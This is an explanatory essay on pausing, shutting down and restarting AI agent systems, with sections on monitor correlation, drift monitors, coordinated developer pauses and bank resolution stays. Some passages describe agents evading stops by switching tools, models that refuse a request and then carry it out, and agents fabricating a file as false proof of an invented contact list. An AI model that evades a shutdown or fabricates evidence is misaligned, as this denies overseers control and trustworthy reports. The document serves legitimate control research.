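In the extreme case, the twenty monitors behave like one. The platform pauses wrongly in 1% of weeks and catches 30% of real faults, however many alarms the rule requires. That is slightly better than the two-alarm rule achieved with independent operators, but it catches less than half as many faults as the one-alarm rule did. With independent operators, a three-alarm rule would cut wrongful pauses to 0.1% of weeks, but here they stay at 1%. The greatest danger is probably that someone sees twenty alarms at once, takes them for overwhelming evidence and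 orders a shutdown, when they are no stronger evidence than a single alarm.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same developer agreed only about two percentage points more often on that leaderboard and seven on another. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

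Later studies support this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. The comparison resembles the choice between pausing on one alarm and requiring several, although an exam has no penalty for false alarms.

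Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings had been unrelated, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of that agreement is justified, since the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were unsuitable. Still, when one model underrates an applicant, the models used by other firms may do the same, and when one monitor misses a fault, other monitors may miss it too.

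All of these studies measured answers, predictions or ratings, and alarms about agents may be more or less correlated than those. It is therefore sensible to include at least one trigger that uses no language model, such as the $5,000 limit or the buyer's telephone call. Sharing models also makes a fault less likely to affect only three operators, because so many agents are built on the same few models that a flaw in one model could affect most of the platform in the same hour.

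### Drift that no single step reveals

An agent can go wrong through a series of actions, none of which would justify a stop on its own. If the purchasing agent accepts a 2% price rise on each monthly carton order, the manufacturer is paying about 27% more after twelve rises, though no order looks odd compared with the one before. Comparing each price with a fixed baseline, such as January's, would catch this drift. Drift across different kinds of action is harder to catch. The agent's job includes reading a supplier's confidential quote and emailing a competing supplier, but doing the first and then the second may leak the price.

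In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such violations before they happen. They designed 40 simulated office tasks, ten each in communication, data handling, system administration and debugging. Running an agent based on Claude Sonnet through the tasks repeatedly produced 357 records. After each step, they noted the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They used fixed rules to convert these measures into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For instance, reading sensitive data is "mild", and then sending something irreversibly over the network is "violated".

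They used 285 of the records to count how often an agent at each level moved to each other level in one step. These frequencies form a matrix $P$, and the chance that an agent at level $i$ reaches "violated" within five steps is the corresponding entry of $P^5$. (This assumes that the next step depends only on the current level, which is roughly but not exactly true in their data.) The chance was 85% from the "mild" level in communication tasks, but under 5% from any level in debugging and system administration. The monitor looks up the chance for the type of task and intervenes when it exceeds a threshold.

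On the remaining 72 records, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. It also flagged four of the 34 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. With so few records, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 83% to 99% for detection and from 5% to 27% for false alarms. A language model that judged each step separately did much worse, catching 52.6% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%. Showing it the last three steps raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

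The comparison probably overstates the monitor's ability, because its inputs include the type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only six of the other 157 did. Someone who flagged every communication and data-handling task without watching the agent would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about what the monitor achieved. The study is good evidence that some kinds of task are much riskier than others, but it doesn't establish that the monitor can tell a dangerous run from a safe one of the same kind.

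Dhodapkar and Pishori also acknowledge that their rules can't account for what an email contains. An agent that read personal data and sent out a properly cleaned summary still counted as a violator, so the 100% figure may be too high.

More than half of the test runs contained a violation, but the share should be far lower in ordinary use. If ten tasks in 1,000 went wrong, a monitor with the same error rates would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 117 false alarms on the rest, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real. An alarm with those odds is enough reason to hold an email until someone has read it, but not nearly enough to justify a shutdown.

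*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of drift that is easier to catch. Several models refused a malicious request in words but later started carrying it out, because the software around them did not treat the refusal as final. Listing this sequence as a trigger would deal with the problem, because the task would pause whenever the model refused it and then called a tool for it.

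Any trigger for drift has to be placed where someone can see the whole sequence of actions. For the purchasing agent, that place is the builder's harness. The mail service handles the email but has no record that the agent read the confidential quote first.

### Reasons to stay silent

The builder may see the sequence and not report it. Raising an alarm loses it fees, worries its other customers and perhaps creates evidence for a lawsuit, while most of the harm from staying silent falls on the manufacturer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. It adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact. A duty to report can't reveal risks that nobody has noticed.

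Even where someone does know, the legal deadlines for reporting incidents are too long for a report to set off a pause in time. Perez lists 15 days for a critical safety incident in California, 72 hours in New York from January 2027, and two to 15 days in the EU, depending on the incident. Both states require disclosure to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither specifies what the authority should do next. The EU's AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about a serious incident before they tell the regulator. Perez proposes that they tell both at once. Operators who want a warning within minutes will have to require it in their contracts.

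Legal protection for people who report problems is also narrow. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. These laws don't protect a technician at the cloud host who notices strange orders for shrink film, because her employer isn't a frontier developer and the harm is far too small. The operators could cover her in their agreement by promising that nobody will be penalised for an alarm raised in good faith. They could also share the cost of wrongful pauses, so that the first firm to raise an alarm doesn't bear all of it.

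An automatic trigger takes the decision to pause away from the firm that would lose by pausing. But someone still sets the threshold, and a builder tired of interruptions can raise it from $5,000 to $50,000 unless changes need the other operators' consent. A stronger version stops the system unless someone keeps renewing its authorisation. Perez describes proposals for processors that run only while their maker or a regulator does this. The manufacturer could do something similar by having the agent's payments login expire every evening unless someone renews it. This would cause a needless stop whenever that person forgot, and after a few months people might renew it without thinking.

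### Coordinated pausing by AI developers

Model developers have the same reasons to stay silent. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a remedy in *Coordinated Pausing*. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume once adequate safeguards were in place. *Coordinated Pausing* considers versions ranging from voluntary pausing under public pressure to a legal requirement, and warns that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law.

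This is a one-alarm rule for an entire industry, so it would have the same problem with false alarms as the twenty operators. Its advantage is that a developer that reports a dangerous result doesn't fall behind, because its rivals stop too. But for the same reason, a developer that was already behind might welcome a doubtful alarm.

Support for some form of coordination grew quickly in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

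The pauses that followed were unilateral. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the Astra slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. It may not have been the first overall, because Anthropic revealed at the end of that month that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April. Anthropic had disclosed neither at the time, so no rival could have paused in response. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came at "a real competitive cost", and the company complains there that it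 makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared threshold based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross it until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. But the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

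Eight days later Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called a complete pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the law to block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would resemble the legally required version of the 2023 scheme, except that one developer's dangerous result would not by itself require the others to stop.

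## Ordering the steps from pause to shutdown and back

Once a trigger fires, the operators have to decide what to stop first. Perez found that none of the forty AI laws, policies and other instruments he surveyed sets an order for the steps of a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, doesn't specify which of its four measures should come first: stopping the model's output, cutting off access, suspending one pattern of use or shutting the system down.

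### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Stopping an escalator is simple, and the main choice is how abruptly to do it. For routine stops, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres), so that riders didn't pitch forward. The emergency button stops the escalator immediately, because someone may be caught in the steps.

A chemical plant must be shut down in a set order because an abrupt halt is dangerous. Its designers plan that order in advance and add layers of protection. Trained operators respond to an alarm first. If they fail, sensors and valves automatically bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment handle whatever those don't stop. In many plants, losing power or a signal also moves the process towards its safe state. Attackers can target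 the automatic layer too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the next train's wheels. That train's driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

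The effect of a passenger alarm on a modern train also depends on where the train is. If someone pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop immediately or at the next platform, where people can get off. This works only if passengers know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track.

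An agent system with several operators has both the plant's problem and the railway's. The builder's software needs to finish recording an order before it stops, and the other firms need to know that a stop is under way. A payments firm that raises an alarm and gets no reply may freeze the manufacturer's whole account on its own. Whoever runs the stop should therefore confirm it to the other operators as soon as it begins.

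### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The machinery standard EN 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them as follows:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
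- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, operators may use a category 2 stop only to change the machine's operating mode, not to shut down in the event of danger. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850.

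Revoking an agent's access is equivalent to cutting a machine's power. In a category 0 stop, the manufacturer revokes the mailbox login and the payments key immediately, whatever the software is doing, so an order may go out without being recorded. In a category 1 stop, the software finishes recording the current order and then loses its access. In a category 2 stop, the software stops acting but its logins remain valid.

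Many pauses would probably be category 2 stops, since leaving the logins alone is the easiest way to make an agent resumable. That is fine while the builder updates a price list. If the operators suspect that the agent is dangerous, they should revoke its logins as well. The case for doing so is stronger than it is for a motor, because an agent might look for ways to finish its task after being stopped. The choice between categories 0 and 1 then depends on whether an unrecorded order would be worse than a few more seconds of activity. For an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, category 0 is better.

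### Five steps, from slowing to shutdown

Between normal running and shutdown there are several milder steps. For the purchasing agent they might look like this:

| Step | What continues | What it costs | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent by delaying each action | All work, but later | Late orders | One action could do serious harm, or reviewers still can't keep up |
| Remove its power to change things | Reading emails, comparing quotes, drafting orders for people to send | Staff time | The drafts are wrong, or reading confidential data is itself a risk |
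| Hold new tasks | Tasks already under way, as drafts only | A growing backlog | The fault affects the tasks under way |
| Pause everything and save the state | Incoming emails and record-keeping | Quotes lapse, and people or a substitute must do the work | The review ends against resuming, or the pause isn't holding |
| Shut down | Orders that suppliers have already accepted | Setting the agent up again | |

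Slowing the agent helps against harm that builds up over many actions, such as a carton price that rises by 2% a month. If a single action could do serious damage, the operators should skip slowing and start by removing the agent's power to change things. Slowing can also keep reviewers from being overloaded. When they have more approvals than they can handle, Reid and colleagues recommend adding delays, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

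Each of the milder steps needs a time limit, so that moving to the next one doesn't depend on someone recognising the danger. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed a high-pressure alarm to a long-standing problem with condensate. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers. If nobody can explain the shrink-film order within an hour, the manufacturer should move to the next step even if the order seems harmless.

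Moving from a pause to a shutdown needs more evidence than one might think, because the pause has already prevented most of the harm. Let $\Delta C$ be the extra cost of the shutdown if nothing is wrong, and $\Delta L$ the extra loss it prevents if something is. Moving on is worthwhile when the probability of a fault satisfies

$$p > \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta L}.$$

The reason to shut an agent down rather than pause it is often doubt about whether the pause is working. In the earlier example, an unnecessary pause cost $200, an unnecessary shutdown cost $10,000 and a bad order would lose $20,000, so an unnecessary shutdown costs $9,800 more than an unnecessary pause. If a pause prevents 95% of the loss and a shutdown 99%, the shutdown prevents only $800 more, and it is worth the extra cost only if the probability of a fault exceeds 92%. The earlier figure of 33% compared a shutdown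 with doing nothing. If the agent may have found a login that nobody listed, so that the pause prevents only half the loss, the shutdown prevents $9,800 more than the pause and the required probability falls to 50%.

### Shutting down the purchasing agent

The builder should block scheduled tasks, new requests and new sub-agents before stopping anything that is running. Otherwise, tasks in the queue, such as the overnight payment, will start on schedule even if nobody is using the agent. The builder should also keep a list of what was blocked, because someone will have to do some of that work by hand, such as ordering the pump seals.

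The next step is to deal with actions in progress. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Similarly, if the agent has already emailed an order to a supplier, the software should record the order before it stops. If the order is still a draft, the software should not send it.

In an orderly stop, the operators halt the software before revoking its logins. Perez points out that when an agent loses one tool, its software may retry, substitute another tool or send the task by a different route. If the manufacturer locks the mailbox while the software is still running, the agent might place its next order through a supplier's web form. But if the operators suspect the software, they should revoke the logins first and accept that some records will be incomplete.

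Instructions the system has already sent, such as a scheduled payment or an offer that a supplier may still accept, remain in effect after the system stops. The operators should list these instructions and contact each recipient, starting with the instruction that takes effect soonest.

If the builder ends the main agent first, it may lose the only list of the sub-agents that agent started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown signal down the chain. The software should therefore send that signal while the main agent is still running, and wait for every sub-agent to confirm.

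The fixed lifetimes that back up this signal work only if no sub-agent can give its own sub-agents more time than it has left. Otherwise a sub-agent with a 15-minute lifetime could start a successor in its fourteenth minute, and the chain might never end. Caps limit the damage until the sub-agents expire, and Reid and colleagues would cap calls to outside services and resource use as well as the number of sub-agents. If three sub-agents each have a 15-minute lifetime and a limit of 20 calls an hour, they can make at most 15 more calls after a lost signal.

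These controls don't reach tasks that the agent has passed to another firm's agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that interrupting work spread across many agents requires reliably tracking everything that an agent has started or delegated. With that record, the manufacturer can at least ask the other firm to stop.

Finally, the operators revoke the remaining logins and open sessions, and make sure that the agent stays stopped. On 5 July 2013, the driver of a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil parked it for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters rightly followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, but with the engine stopped, the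 air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

One operator can accidentally restart an agent that another has stopped. If the pause is only a setting in the memory of the builder's server, the cloud host may erase it by restarting the server, and the agent will resume with its logins still valid. The builder should store the setting somewhere that survives a restart, and the manufacturer should not rely on that setting alone. Copying the logs before anyone cuts the power is also worthwhile, since a sudden cut can corrupt them.

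### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

Stopping agents one by one is too slow when many of them cause harm together. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which a small price cut by one seller makes many buying agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next seller, and the cycle repeats. No single agent has malfunctioned, so a trigger that monitors agents individually may never fire.

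Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measure of risk crosses a threshold. The measures could include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The circuit breaker would raise the cost of transactions or limit the busiest agents after a mild breach, and pause all non-essential activity after a severe one. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

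Stock exchanges already escalate from pauses to a shutdown. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index during a day halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The halts give traders time to check whether the news justifies the price. But traders who see a halt coming and fear being unable to sell during it have a reason to sell beforehand. Those sales push the index closer to the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect.

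*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. As prices neared the threshold, volatility rose sharply and trading spiked, which made a halt more likely. The paper's data from real markets supported the model. According to MIT Sloan, the breaker also generally lowered the overall price level, which suggests that a circuit breaker has drawbacks even on days when it doesn't halt trading.

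China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall, which left little room between the two. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the market on 4 and 7 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery. The magnet effect also appears in individual stocks with a daily price ceiling. By one measure in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), the pull towards the ceiling grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt, though the sample was small.

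This evidence all comes from stock markets, and AI agents may behave differently. Still, a purchasing agent with information about an approaching halt and a quote that expires on Thursday would have a similar reason to order early. Reid and colleagues advise hiding the trigger conditions from the participants, and Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring from the agents. To prepare for a halt, the operators do need to know what it will stop and how long it might last, but they can be told this without being told the exact threshold.

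Changing what triggers the halt may also help. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, tying the halt to volatility instead of a price level reduces the side effects. For agents, that would mean monitoring how erratic their orders are as well as their total. A gradual slowdown might also work, since an agent gains less by rushing to act before a short delay than before a complete halt.

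### What takes over during a stop

The manufacturer still needs cartons while its agent is off. A fallback is whatever takes over the agent's work, such as a simpler model, another service or a person working by phone.

A model provider can keep a weaker, more trusted model ready to handle customers' requests when the provider has to stop the main one. Anthropic did something similar during normal operation of Claude Fable 5, using classifiers to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. But this relied on the classifiers recognising risky requests, and the US government justified its June suspension by pointing to a way around the safeguards. In an emergency it is safer to divert every request, because the provider then doesn't have to identify the dangerous ones.

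The main cost is spare computing capacity. If the weaker model needs a fifth of the main model's computing power per request, keeping enough idle hardware for all customers adds 20% to the provider's hardware, while keeping enough for the most urgent tenth of requests adds only 2%. Once the main model is off, the provider can load the weaker one onto the freed machines and serve the rest. That plan fails if the machines are the problem, and customers who can't wait even a few minutes need capacity that is already running.

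The builder has to prepare as well, by testing in advance whether instructions written for the stronger model work with the weaker one. It could also limit the weaker model to drafting orders for people to approve.

A fallback can provide less than the normal service. Perez proposes a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum during an AI stoppage, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water supplied. For the manufacturer, the minimum might be ordering the parts that production can't continue without, which would include the pump seals but not the shrink film. Staff can order those parts by hand if they still know how. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people so that they keep their skills, which means paying for some manual work even when the agent is running well.

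A fallback can also share the fault that caused the stop. An older model from the same developer may be vulnerable to the same malicious prompt, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Changing the model may not help if the fault is in the data. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which agents running on different companies' models were organising an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared folder, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

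Another model reading the same folder might well have joined the search, so the purchasing agent's fallback should start from a copy of the supplier records made before the fault and have its own login with fewer permissions. The builder should also turn off any automatic switch to a second model when the operators have stopped the agent for its behaviour.

### Restarting in order

Lifting a stop should not start anything by itself. Under the emergency-stop standard, as iTeh Standards summarises it, someone has to reset the machine by hand at the place where the stop began, and the reset only permits a restart. Similarly, lifting the pause should not release the overnight payment, which may no longer be due. Once the people with the authority to approve a restart have done so, the technical work might go in this order:

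1. **Repair every copy.** After the 737 MAX grounding, each aircraft needed the required corrections before it could fly again, and the regulator had set no date for the fleet's return. An agent that still runs the faulty version should likewise stay off, even if the others are back.
2. **Bring the records up to date.** The manufacturer compares the agent's records with those of its suppliers, its bank and its own staff. If someone ordered the seals by telephone, the agent's saved task to order them has to go. So does any false information that helped cause the fault.
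3. **Restore the services underneath.** The network and the directories that route traffic come first, then the servers and data, the model and the agent's software. The Google Cloud outage in May showed why the directories can't wait.
4. **Let the agent read but not act.** It gets new logins, since someone may have copied the old ones, and drafts orders for people to check.
5. **Restore its power to act in stages.** It might start with a limit of $500 an order and return to its usual limit after a day without problems.
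6. **Release the waiting tasks and sub-agents last**, in small batches.

The batches matter because restarting all services at once can cause a second failure. Suppose a model provider can handle 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 800. After an hour's stop, 48,000 requests are waiting. The provider can clear only 200 of these a minute on top of its normal load, so it needs at least four hours to catch up. If they all arrive in the first minute, it answers 1,000, and the rest time out and are sent again along with new requests. The provider may then spend its capacity answering requests the senders have already abandoned, and stay overloaded although nothing is broken. Railway's retried requests to GitHub in the May outage caused this kind of problem.

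Releasing 150 waiting requests a minute would keep the total at 950 a minute, within the provider's capacity, and clear the backlog in five hours and 20 minutes. If half the requests are out of date and the operators discard them first, the time falls to two hours and 40 minutes. Customers' software can spread out its retries by waiting a random time before each one, and longer after each failure.

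Purchasing agents can also overload a supplier. After a long stop, many manufacturers will be short of cartons, and agents built on the same model may all choose the cheapest seller in the same minute. If the platform restarts the agents in groups and updates stock levels and prices between groups, later groups can order from other sellers.

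## How financial contracts delay termination rights when a bank fails

A system is hard to shut down in an orderly way if every party may leave as soon as one does. Banking has had this problem for decades. When a large bank fails, thousands of firms can gain the right to end their contracts with it at once, and many can also end contracts with healthy companies in the same group. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have tried to prevent these mass terminations with a temporary stay, which briefly suspends termination rights that have already been triggered.

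### Derivatives, default and netting

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Suppose a city has borrowed $100 million at an interest rate that moves with the market. To make its costs predictable, it signs a swap with a bank. The city pays the bank a fixed 4% a year on $100 million, and the bank pays the city the market rate. If the market rate falls to 2%, the city pays a net $2 million a year. The city is then "out of the money", meaning it would have to pay to end the swap.

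Firms that trade derivatives with each other usually sign an ISDA Master Agreement, a standard contract from the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). One agreement can cover hundreds of trades. It lists events of default, such as missing a payment or going bankrupt. If one party defaults, the other (its counterparty) has an early termination right, which lets it end all the trades ahead of schedule. Under some agreements, the trades end automatically.

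ISDA's *Assessment Methodology for the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes* (2013), a letter to regulators, explains that termination is only the first step of close-out netting. The parties then value the trades and combine them into a single debt. Suppose a bank owes a pension fund $10 million on one trade and $4 million on another, and the fund owes the bank $9 million on a third. After netting, the bank owes $5 million. If the bank is bankrupt and pays its creditors 21 cents on the dollar, the fund collects about $1 million. Without netting, the fund would have to pay its $9 million but would collect only $2.9 million of the $14 million it is owed, so it would pay out about $6 million more than it received. Firms that trade derivatives therefore care a great deal about anything that might interfere with netting.

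A cross-default clause treats a default under another contract, or by a related company, as a default under this one. Such a clause makes sense for a firm that trades with a small subsidiary only because the parent company guarantees the subsidiary's debts. If the parent goes bankrupt, the guarantee may be worthless, and the firm will want to end the contract before the subsidiary fails too.

### A healthy company with a bankrupt sister

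Suppose a banking group owns a mortgage lender and a derivatives dealer, and the mortgage lender goes bankrupt. The dealer has never missed a payment. Fifty firms owe it $11 million each, it owes fifty others $10 million each, and it has $30 million in cash. Leaving collateral aside, its assets of $580 million exceed its debts of $500 million by $80 million. But its contracts with all hundred firms have a cross-default clause that covers the mortgage lender.

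The fifty firms that the dealer owes end their contracts and demand $500 million at once. The fifty that owe it money keep their contracts open, because ending them would require paying $11 million each, and use the default as grounds to suspend their payments. The dealer now has $30 million in cash to meet demands for $500 million.

The dealer may soon be insolvent as well as short of cash. A firm that ends a contract can generally claim the cost of replacing it, and replacements are expensive in a panic. If each replacement costs $12 million instead of $10 million, the dealer's debts rise from $500 million to $600 million, and its $80 million surplus becomes a $20 million deficit. The same can then happen to any other company in the group whose contracts list the dealer's failure as grounds for termination.

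### Lehman Brothers in 2008

Much the same thing happened at Lehman Brothers, except that the parent company failed first, filing for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 6,000 derivatives contracts covering more than 900,000 trades. These trades had a face value of about $35 trillion, roughly 5% of the world total. One of the main derivatives subsidiaries, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, did not file until 3 October. But the parent had guaranteed almost all of the group's derivatives, so its filing was already an event of default.

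By 13 November, 733,000 trades had ended. About 80% of Special Financing's counterparties ended their contracts within five weeks. These counts are rough because Lehman's estate reported different totals at different times. By the estate's figures, some 2,700 contracts across the group were still open in January 2009, but they contained only 2% of the trades.

Many of the counterparties that did not terminate their contracts owed Lehman money. Some were cities and non-profit organisations with swaps like the one described above. They did not terminate because they would have had to make a large payment, and they also withheld their regular payments on the grounds that Lehman was in default.

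Settling the contracts took much longer than ending them. Lehman and each counterparty had to agree on which trades existed and what they were worth, at a time when dealers' buying and selling prices were far apart. They had settled 6% of the contracts by July 2009 and 84% by the end of 2012.

The amount of money the terminations destroyed is uncertain. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abrupt filing cost Lehman's estate up to $75 billion, partly through derivatives that it could otherwise have unwound. They also cite the opposing view that the estate lost little on derivatives, because counterparties had overstated their claims and the court later overturned some of those claims. The $75 billion estimate doesn't isolate the effect of termination rights, since Lehman had barely planned for bankruptcy and hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed.

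The case for a stay rests more on the harm to everyone else. The Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017) describes how that harm spreads. A bank facing thousands of demands for cash sells securities quickly, which pushes their price down. Other firms that hold the same securities record losses, must post more collateral on their own loans, and sell in turn. Counterparties that seize and sell the bank's collateral push prices down further. The bank may also withdraw credit from other firms, and its surviving subsidiaries lose the trades that offset their risks.

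Each counterparty may still be right to leave, since the first to get out recovers the most. Bankruptcy law normally prevents this race with an automatic stay, which stops creditors from seizing the debtor's property outside the court's process. But the US Bankruptcy Code largely exempts derivatives and similar contracts from the stay. The stay also wouldn't have helped the dealer in the example, because it generally protects only the bankrupt company.

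### What a temporary stay suspends

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators, sets the international standard for a stay. The standard isn't legally binding, but national regimes have followed it. It applies to resolution, in which a public authority takes control of a failing bank and keeps its essential services going while shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

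The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), whose main text dates from 2011, says that the start of resolution should not by itself allow counterparties to end their contracts with a bank, provided the bank continues to perform them. If the contracts do allow it, the resolution authority should be able to suspend that right for a strictly limited time, for example two business days, while it tries to transfer the contracts to a sound company, such as another bank or a bridge bank (a temporary company set up to keep the business running).

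The FSB's *Temporary stay on early termination rights*, an annex to the standard, adds conditions that protect the counterparties:

- The stay suspends only the termination rights that arise from the resolution. If the bank misses a payment or fails to return collateral before, during or after the stay, the counterparty can leave immediately.
- The authority must transfer all of a counterparty's contracts under the same netting agreement, or none of them. Otherwise it could sell the trade on which the pension fund owes $9 million and leave behind the two on which the fund is a creditor.
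- The company that takes over the contracts assumes all the failed bank's obligations, and the counterparty can leave if that company later defaults.
- If the authority decides against a transfer, or the stay runs out first, the counterparty can close out at once.

Creditors also have a right to compensation if they receive less than they would have in an ordinary liquidation.

The US resolution laws are the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which covers banks, and Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which covers other financial companies whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Under both, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes over the failed company. Since 2019, a separate rule has required the largest banking groups to include certain terms in their contracts. The EU's equivalent rules are in its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive.

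| | US resolution laws | US contract rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restricts | Counterparties of a company that the FDIC takes over | Counterparties of the largest global banking groups, through terms in their contracts | Counterparties of a bank in resolution |
| What they can't do | End or net contracts, or sell collateral, because the company has failed | End contracts with one company, or suspend payments to it, because a related company has failed | End contracts because the bank is in resolution |
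| For how long | Until the end of the next business day | Indefinitely, or for about two days if the failed company was a guarantor and nobody replaces it | Until midnight at the end of the business day after the authority publishes its notice |
| When they can still leave | The company misses a payment | The company itself fails, or it or its guarantor misses a payment | The bank misses a payment, a delivery or a collateral call |
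| What must happen before time runs out | The FDIC transfers the contracts to a sound company, which makes the suspension permanent | A sound company takes over the guarantee, or the guarantor stays responsible while it reorganises | The authority transfers the contracts, or restores the bank's capital by writing down its debts |

Under Title II, the FDIC can also keep a healthy subsidiary's contracts in force after the parent fails. If the parent had guaranteed those contracts, the FDIC must transfer the guarantee within one business day or give the counterparties adequate protection in some other way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act has no equivalent, so when a bank failed, counterparties of its sister companies could still use their cross-default rights.

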